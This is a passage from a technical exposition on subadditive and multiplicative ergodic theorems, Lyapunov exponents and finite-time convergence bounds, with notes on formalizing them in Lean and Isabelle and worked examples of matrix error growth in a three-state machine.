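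u(n, x) ≤ (Birkhoff sum of u(N)/N over n − 2N steps) + boundary terms.

The boundary terms involve u(1) only near the start and end of the orbit, so they become negligible when divided by n. The lemma is `subcocycle_bounded_by_birkhoffN`. Averaging over the choices matters because a single choice would produce Birkhoff averages for Tᴺ, which may not be ergodic even if T is. For example, the machine that alternates between Busy and Idle is ergodic, but its state never changes if we look only at every second step.

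By Birkhoff's theorem, the limit of u(n, x)/n is at most the conditional expectation of u(N)/N given the invariant sigma-algebra. Integrating shows that the mean of the limit is at most the mean of u(N)/N for every N, and therefore at most the infimum of those means, which is the average.

For the lower bound, Gouëzel again assumes that u is nonpositive and applies Fatou's lemma to −u(n, x)/n. By this lemma, the integral of the liminf of nonnegative functions is at most the liminf of their integrals. Reversing the signs shows that the mean of the limit is at least the average. If the average is finite, the two bounds agree, and Scheffé's lemma then gives convergence in L¹, as it did for Birkhoff's theorem.

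### One negative mean is enough

In an ergodic system of total measure 1, the long-run rate equals the infimum over n of the mean of u(n)/n, so each of these means is an upper bound on the rate. To prove exponential decay, a user only has to find one n for which the mean is negative.

We can check this on the constant matrix A. The system has a single state of probability 1, so the mean of u(n) is log ‖Aⁿ‖. The power Aⁿ is 0.5ⁿ times the matrix with rows (1, 2n) and (0, 1), so ‖Aⁿ‖ = 0.5ⁿ(n + √(n² + 1)).

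| n | ‖Aⁿ‖ | log ‖Aⁿ‖ divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.207 | +0.188 |
| 2 | 1.059 | +0.029 |
| 3 | 0.770 | −0.087 |
| 10 | 0.020 | −0.393 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | −0.640 |

The value for n = 3 proves that the error decays by at least 8% per step in the long run. The true rate is log 0.5 ≈ −0.693, or 50% per step. It takes about 730 steps to get within 0.01 of that rate, but the third row is enough to prove that the error dies out.

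The check can avoid square roots and logarithms by using another valid matrix norm, the largest row sum of absolute values. A³ has rows (0.125, 0.75) and (0, 0.125), so its norm is 7/8. This is less than 1, which proves decay.

The long-run rate does not depend on the choice of norm, because any two norms on the plane differ by at most a constant factor. But a good choice can give a certificate at a smaller n. Suppose we measure the error by the larger of |first component| and 10 × |second component|. Then a single step multiplies the error by at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so n = 1 is enough.

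If the true rate is negative, some n gives a negative value, but the theorem does not bound how large that n must be. With the original norm, replacing the 1 in A by 1,000 makes the first negative value appear at n = 15, and replacing it by a million moves it to n = 26, although the true rate is log 0.5 in both cases. A search that has found only positive values so far therefore does not settle the sign of the true rate.

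In particular, a positive mean does not prove that an error grows, because the means are only upper bounds on the rate. A lower bound needs a separate argument, which is easy for A. Aⁿ multiplies the vector (1, 0) by exactly 0.5ⁿ, so ‖Aⁿ‖ is at least 0.5ⁿ and the rate is at least log 0.5.

The certificate requires ergodicity. Suppose that half the machines double their error at every step and the other half divide it by ten. The mean of u(1) is (log 2 + log 0.1)/2 ≈ −0.80, but the error grows without bound on half the machines. Without ergodicity, the user must show that the conditional expectation of u(N)/N is negative almost everywhere. The lemma `subcocycle_lim_ereal_atmost_uN_invariants` then gives decay in almost every run.

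For a system with random steps, the mean of u(n) is an integral. A simulation only estimates it, but a proof needs a guaranteed upper bound. For a finite chain with a matrix for each state, the mean is a finite sum over the possible sequences of n states, so a proof assistant can check such a bound. The number of sequences can grow exponentially with n, which is another reason to look for a norm that gives a sufficient bound at small n.

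Another result of Kingman's, a decomposition, helps explain why finite n always overestimates the rate. *Effective Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems for Banach Space Cocycles* (2026) uses it to split a subadditive family into a Birkhoff sum with the correct long-run rate and a nonnegative subadditive remainder. For A, the Birkhoff sum is n log 0.5. The remainder, log(n + √(n² + 1)), accounts for the whole difference between the table and the true rate. The paper uses the decomposition to control growth from every point along an orbit, while Kingman's theorem controls it only from the start. Gouëzel's theory does not include this decomposition.

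### Kingman's theorem in Lean

Nobody appears to have published a Lean proof of Kingman's theorem, in Mathlib or outside it, but one could have been missed because there are large, fast-growing collections of Lean proofs outside Mathlib. On September 21, 2026, Ilin counted 211 completed projects in Lean Pool, 102 written by AI and 39 by people and AI together. Ilin also describes Tau Ceti, a library of AI-contributed mathematics built on Mathlib, which had 1.46 million lines of code. Both are worth searching before starting a proof of the theorem.

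Mathlib now has the two main ingredients, Fekete's lemma and Birkhoff's theorem, so translating the Isabelle proof should be practical. The translation would need the form of Birkhoff's theorem that does not assume ergodicity. It would also have to treat an average of −∞ separately, because Mathlib's version of Fekete's lemma excludes that case.

Proving only decay doesn't require Kingman's theorem. Subadditivity alone gives the bound on u(n, x) by a Birkhoff sum of u(N)/N. Dividing this bound by n and applying Birkhoff's theorem shows that, in an ergodic system, the limsup of u(n, x)/n is at most the mean of u(N)/N. This doesn't prove that u(n, x)/n converges, but convergence is rarely necessary for a safety claim. The result could be stated in Lean as follows.

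```lean
theorem eventually_le_of_mean_lt {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
    {μ : Measure Ω} [IsProbabilityMeasure μ] {T : Ω → Ω}
    (erg : Ergodic T μ) {u : ℕ → Ω → ℝ}
    (integ : ∀ n, Integrable (u n) μ)
    (sub : ∀ i j ω, u (i + j) ω ≤ u i ω + u j (T^[i] ω))
    {N : ℕ} (hN : 0 < N) {c : ℝ}
    (mean : (∫ ω, u N ω ∂μ) < N * c) :
    ∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, ∀ᶠ n in atTop, u n ω ≤ n * c
```

For the matrix A, we can take N = 3 and c = −0.08, since log ‖A³‖ ≈ −0.261 is less than Nc = −0.24. The norm of the product is therefore eventually at most e^(−0.08n). Without the hypothesis `integ`, a family with no mean could satisfy `mean` for any positive c, because its integral would take the junk value 0. The hypothesis `hN` excludes N = 0, where the mean gives no information about growth.

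## Applying growth rates to products of random steps

Many controllers multiply their error by a different factor or matrix at each step. If the error is a single number, Birkhoff's theorem gives its exact long-run growth rate. If the error has two or more components, the order of the steps matters, and a machine can become unstable by switching between modes that are each stable.

### One factor per step

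Suppose the three-state machine multiplies its error by 0.9 in Normal, 2 in Degraded and 10 in Failed. In almost every run, the logarithm of the error then changes at a long-run rate of

(900 log 0.9 + 10 log 2 + log 10)/911 ≈ −0.094

per step, so the error shrinks by about 9% per step. One step in Degraded followed by one in Failed makes the error 20 times larger, but 29 steps in Normal are enough to undo that.

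Rare disasters have little effect on this rate. If we raise the factor for Failed and keep the others fixed, the rate stays negative until the factor reaches about 10³⁸. But the expected size of the error grows once the factor exceeds about 40, by the eigenvalue calculation from the section on stating claims.

Small errors in a nonlinear system also multiply, because by the chain rule the derivative of Tⁿ is the product of the derivatives of T along the orbit. Quas (2016), in *Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems*, shows that the growth rate for T(x) = 4x(1 − x) on [0, 1] is log 2 for almost every starting point, so a small error doubles at each step on average. At this rate, two orbits that start at 0.3 and 0.3 + 10⁻³⁰ would be about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart after 50 steps. The actual distance is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A forecast that starts with thirty correct digits would have no correct digits left after about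 100 steps.

### The Furstenberg–Kesten theorem

Now let the error have several components, and let A(x) be the matrix that multiplies it when the system is in state x. Write P(n, x) for the product A(Tⁿ⁻¹x)···A(Tx)A(x), and log⁺ for the larger of the logarithm and 0. The Furstenberg–Kesten theorem states that if T is ergodic, μ(X) = 1 and log⁺ ‖A‖ is integrable, then (1/n) log ‖P(n, x)‖ converges to the same constant λ₁ for almost every x. This constant is the top Lyapunov exponent, and it may be −∞.

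Quas calls the theorem an immediate corollary of Kingman's, since u(n, x) = log ‖P(n, x)‖ is subadditive. In Isabelle there is one more thing to prove, because `subcocycle u` requires every u(n) to be real-valued and integrable. If the matrices are invertible, this follows from two bounds. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and ‖P‖·‖P⁻¹‖ is at least 1, so

−Σ log⁺ ‖A(Tᵏx)⁻¹‖ ≤ u(n, x) ≤ Σ log⁺ ‖A(Tᵏx)‖,

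where k runs from 0 to n − 1. If log⁺ ‖A⁻¹‖ is integrable too, both sides are Birkhoff sums of integrable functions, so u(n) is integrable. The lower bound also keeps the average above −∞. The Isabelle theorem `kingman_theorem` then applies and gives a finite λ₁. For a machine with finitely many states and an invertible matrix for each, both integrability conditions hold automatically.

### Stable modes, unstable switching

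A machine with two modes might take an error (p, q) to (2q, 0) in one mode and to (0, 2p) in the other. Each mode's matrix has a single nonzero entry, a 2 off the diagonal, and its spectral radius is 0. Its square is zero, so an engineer who tests the modes separately will see every error vanish within two steps. But if the machine alternates between them, the error (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and the norm of the matrix product doubles at every step.

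A small change makes the matrices invertible. Let B take (p, q) to (2q, 0.1p), and let C take it to (0.1q, 2p). Both swap the two components, doubling one and dividing the other by ten. The growth rate now depends on how the machine selects B or C.

| Sequence of modes | Long-run factor per step |
|---|---|
| B at every step | 0.447 |
| B and C in strict alternation | 2 |
| A fair coin toss at every step | 0.447 |
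| Alternation, but with a 0.1% chance of repeating a mode at each step | 0.447 |

When the modes strictly alternate, the same component doubles at every step. Whenever a mode repeats, the two components exchange roles. If repeats keep happening, each component doubles half the time and shrinks half the time, so its long-run factor per step is √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.447. This holds for any positive chance of a repeat.

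The last row of the table shows why it is risky to rely on a growth rate alone. Its rate is negative, which a proof assistant could check, but repeats are 1,000 steps apart on average, and 1,000 doublings multiply an error by about 10³⁰¹. A real machine would break long before the decay began, and a linear model of a nonlinear machine would already have stopped being accurate.

The example also shows that the rate can jump when the transition probabilities change slightly. With no repeats the factor is 2, but with a one-in-a-billion chance of a repeat it is 0.447. A rate proved for estimated probabilities may therefore be far from the true one.

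We can guarantee decay for every order of switching by finding a single norm in which every matrix has norm at most some c < 1. Any product of n matrices then has norm at most cⁿ. This argument requires no probabilities, but no such norm exists for B and C, because alternating them makes the error grow.

### When a product is zero

The original pair of matrices, with a single 2 in each, is a problem in Lean. Suppose we choose the matrix at each step by flipping a fair coin. Once the same matrix comes up twice in a row, which takes three steps on average, the product becomes zero and stays zero, so the true growth rate is −∞.

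Because Mathlib sets log 0 = 0, the computed log norm is n log 2 until the first repeat and 0 from then on. This function is integrable and, because it is never negative, also subadditive. Kingman's theorem therefore applies and gives a growth rate of 0, even though the error has vanished completely.

If the nonzero entries are 1/2 instead of 2, subadditivity fails, as the previous section showed, so the user cannot apply the theorem. This outcome is better because the failed proof reveals the problem.

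A false rate of 0 is merely too pessimistic for an error, but it is dangerous for a signal that has to survive. One could then prove that a vanished signal meets a specification requiring a rate of at least 0.

There are several remedies:

- **Invertible matrices.** If every A(x) is invertible, no product is zero.
- **Extended reals.** Mathlib's `ENNReal.log` has the value −∞ at 0. An Isabelle user can instead truncate the log norm at −Kn, as in the previous section.
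- **No logarithm.** Decay can be stated as ‖P(n, x)‖ ≤ eᶜⁿ for all sufficiently large n, with c < 0. A product of zero satisfies this, as it should. The matching lower bound, eᶜⁿ ≤ ‖P(n, x)‖, correctly fails for a dead signal.

A zero is harmless if it occurs only on a null set. The derivative of 4x(1 − x) is zero at x = 1/2, but almost no orbit reaches that point.

### Oseledets' theorem

The norm of P(n, x) describes the error that grows fastest. Oseledets' multiplicative ergodic theorem, from 1965, gives a rate for every initial error. In the version for matrices that need not be invertible, there are numbers λ₁ > λ₂ > ... > λₖ, the last of which may be −∞, and for almost every x there are nested subspaces

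ℝᵈ = F₁(x) ⊃ F₂(x) ⊃ ... ⊃ Fₖ(x) ⊃ {0}.

An error in Fᵢ(x) but not in the next subspace grows at rate λᵢ. As the system moves from x to Tx, A(x) maps Fᵢ(x) into Fᵢ(Tx).

When B and C strictly alternate, the rates are log 2 and log 0.1. If the run starts with B, the second component doubles at every step, so F₂ consists of the errors (p, 0), which shrink by 90% per step. If the run starts with C, F₂ consists of the errors (0, q).

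A safety claim usually needs only λ₁, because noise will almost always push an error out of F₂. The other rates matter when a designer can act on particular directions. If a system has 100 components but errors grow in only two directions, a controller may need to correct the error in only those two.

A stronger version of the theorem holds when T and the matrices are invertible. The space then splits into a direct sum of subspaces, and a nonzero error in the i-th subspace grows at a rate of exactly λᵢ forward in time and −λᵢ backward. The shift on trajectories that start at time 0 is not invertible, so applying this version to the three-state machine requires first extending the trajectories into the past. Gouëzel's entry includes this construction, called the natural extension. If the system is not ergodic, the rates and even their number can depend on x, as in the version stated in *Lyapunov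 exponents, entropy and mixing for DiPerna-Lions flows* (2025).

The integrability conditions need care when formalizing the theorem from a text. Quas's notes state the condition on A as ∫ log ‖A‖ < ∞. In Lean, an ordinary integral is always a real number, so this condition would exclude nothing. The theorem in the notes also requires ∫ ‖A⁻¹‖ < ∞, which is probably a slip, because a later section requires only that the norm of the inverse be log-integrable. *The Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem of Oseledets* gives the usual conditions, that log⁺ ‖A‖ and log⁺ ‖A⁻¹‖ are integrable.

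Quas sketches a proof by Raghunathan that gets the rates from Kingman's theorem. For each k, the logarithm of the largest factor by which P(n, x) multiplies k-dimensional volumes is subadditive, so it has a long-run rate Lₖ. This factor is the product of the k largest singular values of P(n, x), so the k-th largest singular value has rate Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁, with L₀ = 0. These differences are the Lyapunov exponents, listed with repetitions.

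In the plane, L₂ is the mean of log |det A|. B and C both have determinants of absolute value 0.2, so under alternation the lower rate is log 0.2 − log 2 = log 0.1. Under a fair coin toss, both rates are half of log 0.2. A user with a two-component error can therefore get both rates from Kingman's and Birkhoff's theorems.

Finding the subspaces takes more work. For each n, the proof considers the span of the directions that P(n, x) stretches least. Raghunathan's argument shows that these spans converge exponentially fast as n grows, and that the matrix at each point maps the limiting subspace there into the one at the next point. Errors outside a limiting subspace grow at the next higher rate or faster. The hardest step is to show that errors inside it do not grow too fast, because a tiny component in a fast direction could eventually dominate. The proof of the invertible version also applies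 the theorem to the system run backward, then intersects the resulting subspaces with the original ones.

Neither library appears to have Oseledets' theorem. Gouëzel's entry has no file on it, and a note in LeanEval's *Lai-Sang Young entropy–dimension–Lyapunov theorem* lists both it and Lyapunov exponents as missing from Mathlib.

### Times when nothing is lost

The Isabelle entry does contain a research theorem that is stronger than Kingman's in a different way. In *Subadditive and multiplicative ergodic theorems*, Gouëzel and Karlsson (2020) proved that for almost every starting point, there are infinitely many times up to which a subadditive cocycle is nearly additive at every intermediate time.

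In an example with no randomness, a supplier sells screws in packages of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a(n) is the smallest number of packages that together hold exactly n screws. The sequence is subadditive because the packages for two orders can also fill the combined order. An order of 1,023 screws takes ten packages, and splitting it into two orders never changes that total, so n = 1,023 is a good time. An order of 1,024 takes one package, but splitting off a single screw raises the total to eleven, so n = 1,024 is a bad time.

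In general, suppose that T is ergodic and u has a finite average rate λ. The theorem gives numbers δ₁, δ₂, ... that tend to zero, and infinitely many times n for which

|u(n, x) − u(n − m, Tᵐx) − λm| ≤ mδₘ for every m ≤ n.

The numbers and the times may depend on x. At a good time, removing the first m steps changes the total by about λm, for every m at once. The upper bound on this change follows from Kingman's theorem, because the change is at most u(m, x). The theorem is not enough for the lower bound, because it allows u(n, x) to differ from λn by, for example, √n, which is small compared with n but much larger than m = 10 when n is large.

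To prove the lower half, Gouëzel and Karlsson first assume that T is invertible and measure growth backward from the endpoint y = Tⁿx, so that both totals in the inequality belong to the same point y. If we subtract λ from each step, a violation is a steep drop in the backward total over the last m steps. The total rises by at most an integrable amount at each step and stays small compared with n in the long run. The drops therefore cannot add up to more than the rises, which bounds the proportion of bad times.

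The endpoint y = Tⁿx changes with n, so knowing that each y has infinitely many good times would not be enough. But T preserves the measure, so the chance that n is bad for Tⁿx equals the chance that it is bad for x. Since bad times have low density, this chance is low for most n. The proof then passes to the natural extension to remove the assumption that T is invertible.

Gouëzel and Karlsson describe the formalization as a test of whether proof assistants are usable for current research. The version in the Archive of Formal Proofs (*Theory Gouezel_Karlsson*) is slightly more general than the published one because it does not assume ergodicity.

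The Isabelle version omits the paper's main application, which concerns random compositions of semicontractions, maps that never increase the distance between two points. It shows that if such a composition moves a point away at a steady speed, the point also moves in a consistent direction. A horofunction, which is a limit of functions that compare distances to a point as that point moves off to infinity, describes the direction. According to the comments in the Archive of Formal Proofs, the application "requires too many further notions" for Isabelle at the time. The omission matters for matrix products because, in finite dimensions, the paper's results on invertible operators give a statement equivalent to Oseledets' theorem.

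The entry's file `Kohlberg_Neyman_Karlsson` is about an earlier theorem of Kohlberg and Neyman on iterating a single semicontraction of a convex set in a Banach space. The theorem gives a linear functional of norm 1 that grows along the orbit at the same rate as the norm.

### Young's and Pesin's formulas in Lean

By late November 2026, lean-eval listed three theorems about Lyapunov exponents as solved by Axiom Prover, which also proved the multiple recurrence theorem. All three concern an invertible map of the plane, with the map and its inverse both twice continuously differentiable, and an ergodic probability measure μ on a compact invariant set.

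They relate the exponents to entropy, the rate at which observations of the system supply new information. The Margulis–Ruelle inequality bounds the entropy by the sum of the positive exponents. Lai-Sang Young's formula, from 1982, gives its exact value when λ₁ > 0 > λ₂:

entropy = dim(μ) × λ₁|λ₂| / (λ₁ + |λ₂|),

where dim(μ) is the dimension of the measure. For example, Smale's horseshoe map can stretch by a factor of 3 in one direction and shrink by a factor of 3 in the other. Its most random invariant measure has entropy log 2, or one bit per step, so the formula gives a dimension of 2 log 2/log 3 ≈ 1.26.

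The third theorem is a case of Pesin's formula. According to LeanEval's *Pesin entropy formula (symplectic surface case)*, the Lean statement replaces the usual assumption about the map's derivative with two of its consequences, that μ has dimension 2 and that λ₂ = −λ₁. Substituting these into Young's formula gives an entropy of λ₁. Applying the result to an area-preserving map therefore requires proving the two consequences first.

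All three statements use the same definitions, which were written for the benchmark because Mathlib had none. The exponents are defined as limsups, so the statements make sense without a proof that the limits exist, and entropy is defined as a supremum. The exponents and entropy can take junk values when the quantities involved are unbounded, as noted in LeanEval's remarks on Young's formula, but smoothness on a compact set rules this out.

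There appears to be no public account of how Axiom Prover proved these theorems. The textbook proof of Young's formula outlined by LeanEval uses Oseledets' theorem and several other tools that were not in Mathlib, so the prover must have either formalized substitutes or proved the formula another way. LeanEval accepts submissions from private repositories, so a solved problem may not have a public proof.

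There is therefore no sign yet of a Lyapunov theory that other Lean users can build on. Even if the code appears, a user would have to generalize its exponents from derivatives of a single map of the plane to products of matrices chosen by a Markov chain. For the robot arm, the practical approach in Lean is still to find one n for which the mean log norm is negative.

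## Getting bounds that hold at a finite time

By Birkhoff's theorem, the fraction of time the three-state machine spends in Failed tends to 1/911 in almost every run. This limit alone gives no information about the first million steps, because changing the first million terms of a sequence does not change its limit. Someone who plans to run the machine for a year needs a bound that holds at a specific finite time.

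### Why there is no general rate

Birkhoff's theorem implies that for any positive ε and λ there is a time N after which, with probability at least 1 − λ, the average never again moves by more than ε, but finding N is difficult.

No formula for N works for every system. For example, a sticky machine keeps its current state with probability 1 − δ at each step and otherwise draws a new one, which is Failed with probability 1/911 and Normal with probability 910/911. For every δ > 0 this machine is stationary and ergodic, and the share of steps it spends in Failed tends to 1/911. But if δ is one in a billion, 99.9% of these machines never draw a new state in the first million steps, so their share is still 0 or 1. Making δ smaller can make the wait for a new draw as long as we like.

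Fixing the map does not help if the set we are counting can be arbitrary. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007), in *Local stability of ergodic averages*, cite a theorem of Krengel about invertible ergodic maps of the unit interval that preserve length. Take any such map and any sequence aₙ that tends to zero, however slowly. Then there is a set A such that, in almost every run, the share of time in A misses its limit by more than aₙ infinitely often. (Their formula has a limit where it needs a limsup. With a limit, the share would have to miss at every late step, but by Atkinson's lemma it comes within 1/n of its limit infinitely often.)

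No program can compute N from every description of T and f. Avigad and colleagues prove this with a single computable system that has no computable rate of convergence. Divide [0, 1) into intervals of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, one for each computer program. If program i halts after j steps, T rotates interval i by 1/2ʲ of the interval's length. If the program never halts, T does not move any point of the interval. Let f be 1 on the left half of each interval and 0 on the right half. We can calculate T to any accuracy, because running program i for j steps determines the rotation of interval i to within 1/2ʲ of the interval's length.

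Suppose we could compute a time N after which the averages move by at most 1/4, except on a set smaller than a quarter of interval i. If program i halts at a step j with 2ʲ ≥ 4N, the rotation is so slow that at least half of the interval still has an average of exactly 0 or 1 at time N. Those averages later move to 1/2, which contradicts the choice of N. So if program i halts, it does so within log₂(4N) steps, and we could decide whether it halts by running it for that long. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

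Every interval in this example is invariant, so the system is far from ergodic. For a computable ergodic system, Avigad and colleagues prove that a rate is always computable. A remark by Avigad and Rute (2012), in *Oscillation and the mean ergodic theorem for uniformly convex Banach spaces*, suggests a short argument for the mean-square version. Subtract the integral from f, and let e(n) be the root mean square of the average over n steps. Any m steps consist of blocks of length n plus fewer than n left over, so

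e(m) ≤ e(n) + n‖f‖/m,

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f. We can therefore calculate e(1), e(2), e(3) and so on until one is small enough, and that value controls all much later times. The search always ends, but for the sticky machine it takes billions of steps.

### A bound on every average at once

The maximal inequality from the section on Lean needs neither a rate nor ergodicity. It bounds the probability that some average of |f| exceeds α by ‖f‖₁/α, where ‖f‖₁ is the integral of |f|. If the three-state machine starts in its stationary distribution, the integral of `failed` is 1/911, so the probability that the share of failures ever exceeds 1% is at most 100/911, or about 0.11. If the machine starts in Normal instead, we divide this bound by the stationary probability of Normal and get 1/9.

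This figure can't be improved for any ergodic system that fails in 1/911 of its steps, because the share of failures in such a system reaches 1% at some time with probability exactly 100/911. We can see why by going through a long run backward and treating each failure as a job that takes 100 steps to process. The processor is then busy 100/911 of the time, and it is busy at a given step exactly when the share of failures, counted forward from that step, reaches 1% at some time. The regular machine from the section on recurrence fails once every 911 steps, so its share reaches 1% only if the first failure comes within 100 steps.

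Nearly all of the probability for the three-state machine also comes from early failures. A supervisor who scrapped every machine whose share reached 1% would lose 11% of them, mostly within the first 100 steps. With a threshold of 0.2%, the inequality only bounds the probability by 500/911, or 55%. The inequality is most useful when the threshold is far above the long-run average, or when combined with other information about late times.

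### Metastability

A rate of convergence gives a time after which the averages stay within ε of each other forever. Avigad and colleagues look for something easier to find, a time n such that the averages stay within ε of the average at n until time K(n), where K is a function chosen in advance, such as K(n) = 2n. Terence Tao named this property metastability. If such an n exists for every ε and every K, the averages converge. If they didn't, then for some ε, every n would have a later time at which the average had moved by more than ε, and no n would work for a K chosen to reach those times.

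An increasing sequence in [0, 1] shows why this is easier. It can stay flat for arbitrarily long before it rises, so no single rate of convergence holds for all such sequences. But it cannot rise by more than 0.01 in each of the 100 windows from 1 to K(1), from K(1) to K(K(1)), and so on, because its total rise is at most 1. At least one of those windows is therefore stable, and we can compute where the 100th ends.

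The proof for Birkhoff averages uses a similar increasing sequence, taken from the mean ergodic theorem. That theorem splits f into an invariant part and a limit of combinations of f − Tf, Tf − T²f and so on, where Tf means f∘T. As we allow more of these differences, the length of the best approximation to f increases but never exceeds ‖f‖. Whenever this length barely changes over a long enough range, the averages are stable over a corresponding stretch.

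The resulting bound on n is explicit and depends only on K and ‖f‖/ε. For the three-state machine with ε = 0.001 and K(n) = 2n, it has about 8 million digits.

That bound concerns the mean square over all runs. For single runs, Avigad and colleagues derive another bound from an inequality of Errett Bishop. It guarantees that in at least one of the first 320 million windows, the share of failures stays within 0.001 throughout with probability at least 95%. *The Pointwise Ergodic Theorem on Finitely Additive Spaces* (Neri, 2025) gives a bound for invertible systems that depends on ‖f‖₁, which is small when failures are rare. It needs about 9,600c windows for the same guarantee, where c is a constant that the paper does not evaluate. Neri's bound also holds for probabilities that are additive only for finitely many sets at a time. Almost-sure convergence in its usual form can fail for such probabilities,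 but statements about finite stretches still hold.

Logicians have begun to explain why such bounds exist. *A Systematic Way of Analysing Proofs in Probability Theory* (Neri, Oliva and Pischke, 2026) proves that a large class of nonconstructive proofs of "with probability one" statements must contain computable bounds that do not depend on the underlying probability space. *Logical Metatheorems for Abstract Spaces axiomatized in Positive Bounded Logic II* (2026) treats the dominated convergence theorem, which the Isabelle proof of Birkhoff's theorem uses. In the dominated convergence theorem's metastable form, a bound for the functions yields a bound for their integrals.

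Metastability has a serious weakness for safety claims, because the averages in a stable stretch need not be near their limit and can move again once the stretch ends. For example, the sticky machine's share is usually stable at 0 or 1 for the first million steps.

### Counting fluctuations

The averages make k ε-fluctuations if there are k successive periods, overlapping at most at their endpoints, in each of which the average at the end differs from the one at the start by at least ε. A sequence converges exactly when this number is finite for every ε. Unlike the time N, the number of fluctuations has a bound that works for every system. Jones, Ostrovskii and Rosenblatt proved in 1996 that for any increasing times t₁, t₂, t₃, ...,

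Σ ‖Aₜₖ₊₁f − Aₜₖf‖² ≤ 625‖f‖²,

where Aₜf is the average over t steps and the sum runs over k. Avigad and Rute state the result for every linear map of a Hilbert space that never makes a vector longer. (The constant is 5⁴. Text copied from the slides of van Doorn (2026), in *Towards formalizing variation estimates for commuting transformations*, can lose the exponent and read 54.)

Each fluctuation adds at least ε² to the sum, so there are at most 625(‖f‖/ε)² of them. For the three-state machine, ‖f‖² is 1/911, so with ε = 0.001 the bound is about 686,000, while the actual number of fluctuations is about 60.

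A more elementary bound, also from Avigad and Rute, is tighter for any realistic run. Extending an average from n steps to n + k changes it by at most 2k‖f‖/(n + k). For this machine, a change of 0.001 therefore requires the run to grow by at least 1.5%. There can be at most 4(log α)‖f‖/ε fluctuations between steps N and αN, or about 3,700 in the first trillion steps. The bound of 686,000 is smaller only for runs longer than about 10²²⁴⁸ steps.

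The dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable in general. Avigad and Rute show this by combining u rotating pointers, each turning half as fast as the one before. A pointer's average position is far from the center after half a turn and at the center after a full turn, so some pointer causes a fluctuation each time the number of steps doubles, for u doublings. With ‖f‖ = 1 and ε = 1/(2√u), there are u = 1/(4ε²) fluctuations.

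These counts use mean squares, so they describe a fleet of machines. An inequality of Ivanov, which Avigad and colleagues also cite, applies to single runs. If f is never negative, the probability that its averages fall from above β to below α at least k times is at most (α/β)ᵏ. Suppose an alarm switches on when the share of failures rises above 0.4% and switches off when the share falls below 0.2%. In any stationary system, however slowly it converges, the probability that the alarm ever switches off ten times is at most 1/1,024.

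*Ergodic theorem and algorithmic randomness* (Shen, 2023) gives a short proof of the weaker result that the expected number of such crossings is finite when f is bounded. The main step concerns an arbitrary bounded sequence of numbers. When a window of fixed length slides along the sequence, the mean number of crossings over the window's positions has a bound that does not depend on its length. Because T preserves μ, the mean over starting points equals the mean over positions along an orbit, so the same bound holds for the system.

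### Several commuting maps

Avigad and Rute asked whether similar bounds hold for averages of products. Let T₁, ..., T_d be measure-preserving maps that commute with each other, and let M_N(x) be the average of

f₁(T₁ⁱx) f₂(T₂ⁱx) ··· f_d(T_dⁱx)

over i from 0 to N − 1. For the three-state machine, let T₁ be one step, T₂ two steps, and both functions `failed`. Then M_N is the share of times i < N for which the machine is in Failed at both time i and time 2i. Tao had proved in 2007 that such averages converge in mean square for bounded functions on a probability space. In May 2026, van Doorn listed variation bounds as known for up to three maps and open for four or more. Convergence in almost every run was open even for two.

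In August 2026, van Doorn, Durcik, Roos, Slavíková and Thiele answered the question for every d ≥ 2 in *A blueprint for the formalization of norm-variation of multiple ergodic averages*. Their theorem bounds the r-variation, which is the largest possible value of

(Σ ‖M_Nₖ₊₁ − M_Nₖ‖ʳ)^(1/r)

over all increasing sequences of times N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on. The bound is a constant times the product of the norms ‖fⱼ‖₂d, where ‖f‖ₚ is the p-th root of the integral of |f|ᵖ. For two maps and any r ≥ 2, the constant is 2³⁴⁴. For d ≥ 3 the theorem requires r > 2ᵈ⁻¹, and the constant is

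2^(4d+337) × (r/(r − 2ᵈ⁻¹))^(1/r).

Most of the constant comes from an estimate for functions on ℝᵈ. The proof transfers this estimate to general systems by Calderón's principle, an idea similar to Shen's. For each starting point, it records the values of each function along the orbits on a large grid and treats them as a function on ℝᵈ. It then averages over starting points. The edges of the grid become negligible as it grows.

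The theorem contains the case of a single map. On a probability space, let T₁ = T, f₁ = f, T₂ be the identity and f₂ = 1. The identity commutes with every map, and the product is just f(Tⁱx), so M_N is the ordinary Birkhoff average. Since ‖1‖₄ = 1, squaring the bound for r = 2 gives

Σ ‖A_Nₖ₊₁f − A_Nₖf‖² ≤ 2⁶⁸⁸‖f‖₄².

For a real-valued f we can do slightly better by using T for both maps and splitting f into the factors |f|^(1/2) and sign(f)|f|^(1/2). The square of each factor's L⁴ norm is ‖f‖, so the right side becomes 2⁶⁸⁸‖f‖². This is the inequality of Jones, Ostrovskii and Rosenblatt with 2⁶⁸⁸ in place of 625.

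This bound is useless numerically. 2⁶⁸⁸ is about 10²⁰⁷, so for the three-state machine and ε = 0.001 it allows about 10²¹⁰ fluctuations, which is more than the number of steps in any practical run. But any finite bound on the variation implies convergence, however large the constant, so Tao's theorem follows for every d ≥ 2.

### Bounds for one particular machine

Tighter bounds require facts about the particular system, usually how quickly the influence of its past fades. In the three-state machine, correlations between failures are slightly negative and shrink by a factor of about 13 per step. The mean-square distance between the share of failures after n steps and 1/911 is therefore less than 1/(911n), by a calculation from the transition table. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the share exceeds 0.2% after one million steps is less than 0.14%.

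This covers one step at a time, but the maximal inequality extends it to all later steps. Let N be a million, and let g be the share of failures over N steps minus 1/911. The integral of |g| is at most 0.000033, so the probability that any average of g exceeds 0.0007 is less than 5%. Averaging g over n steps gives the share of failures over n steps minus 1/911, with an error of at most N/(2n). So with probability at least 95%, the share of failures stays below 0.2% from step 2.5 billion onward.

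A supermartingale, like the one in the section on stating claims, brings this down to about ten thousand steps. Let V be 1 at Normal, 1.088 at Degraded and 1.8 at Failed. For every state,

(1.8 if the state is Failed, otherwise 1) × expected next V ≤ 1.00088 × V.

In Degraded, for example, the left side is 0.8 + 0.1088 + 0.18 = 1.0888, and the right side is about 1.08896. If the machine has failed k times in its first n steps, let

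W = V × 1.8ᵏ/1.00088ⁿ.

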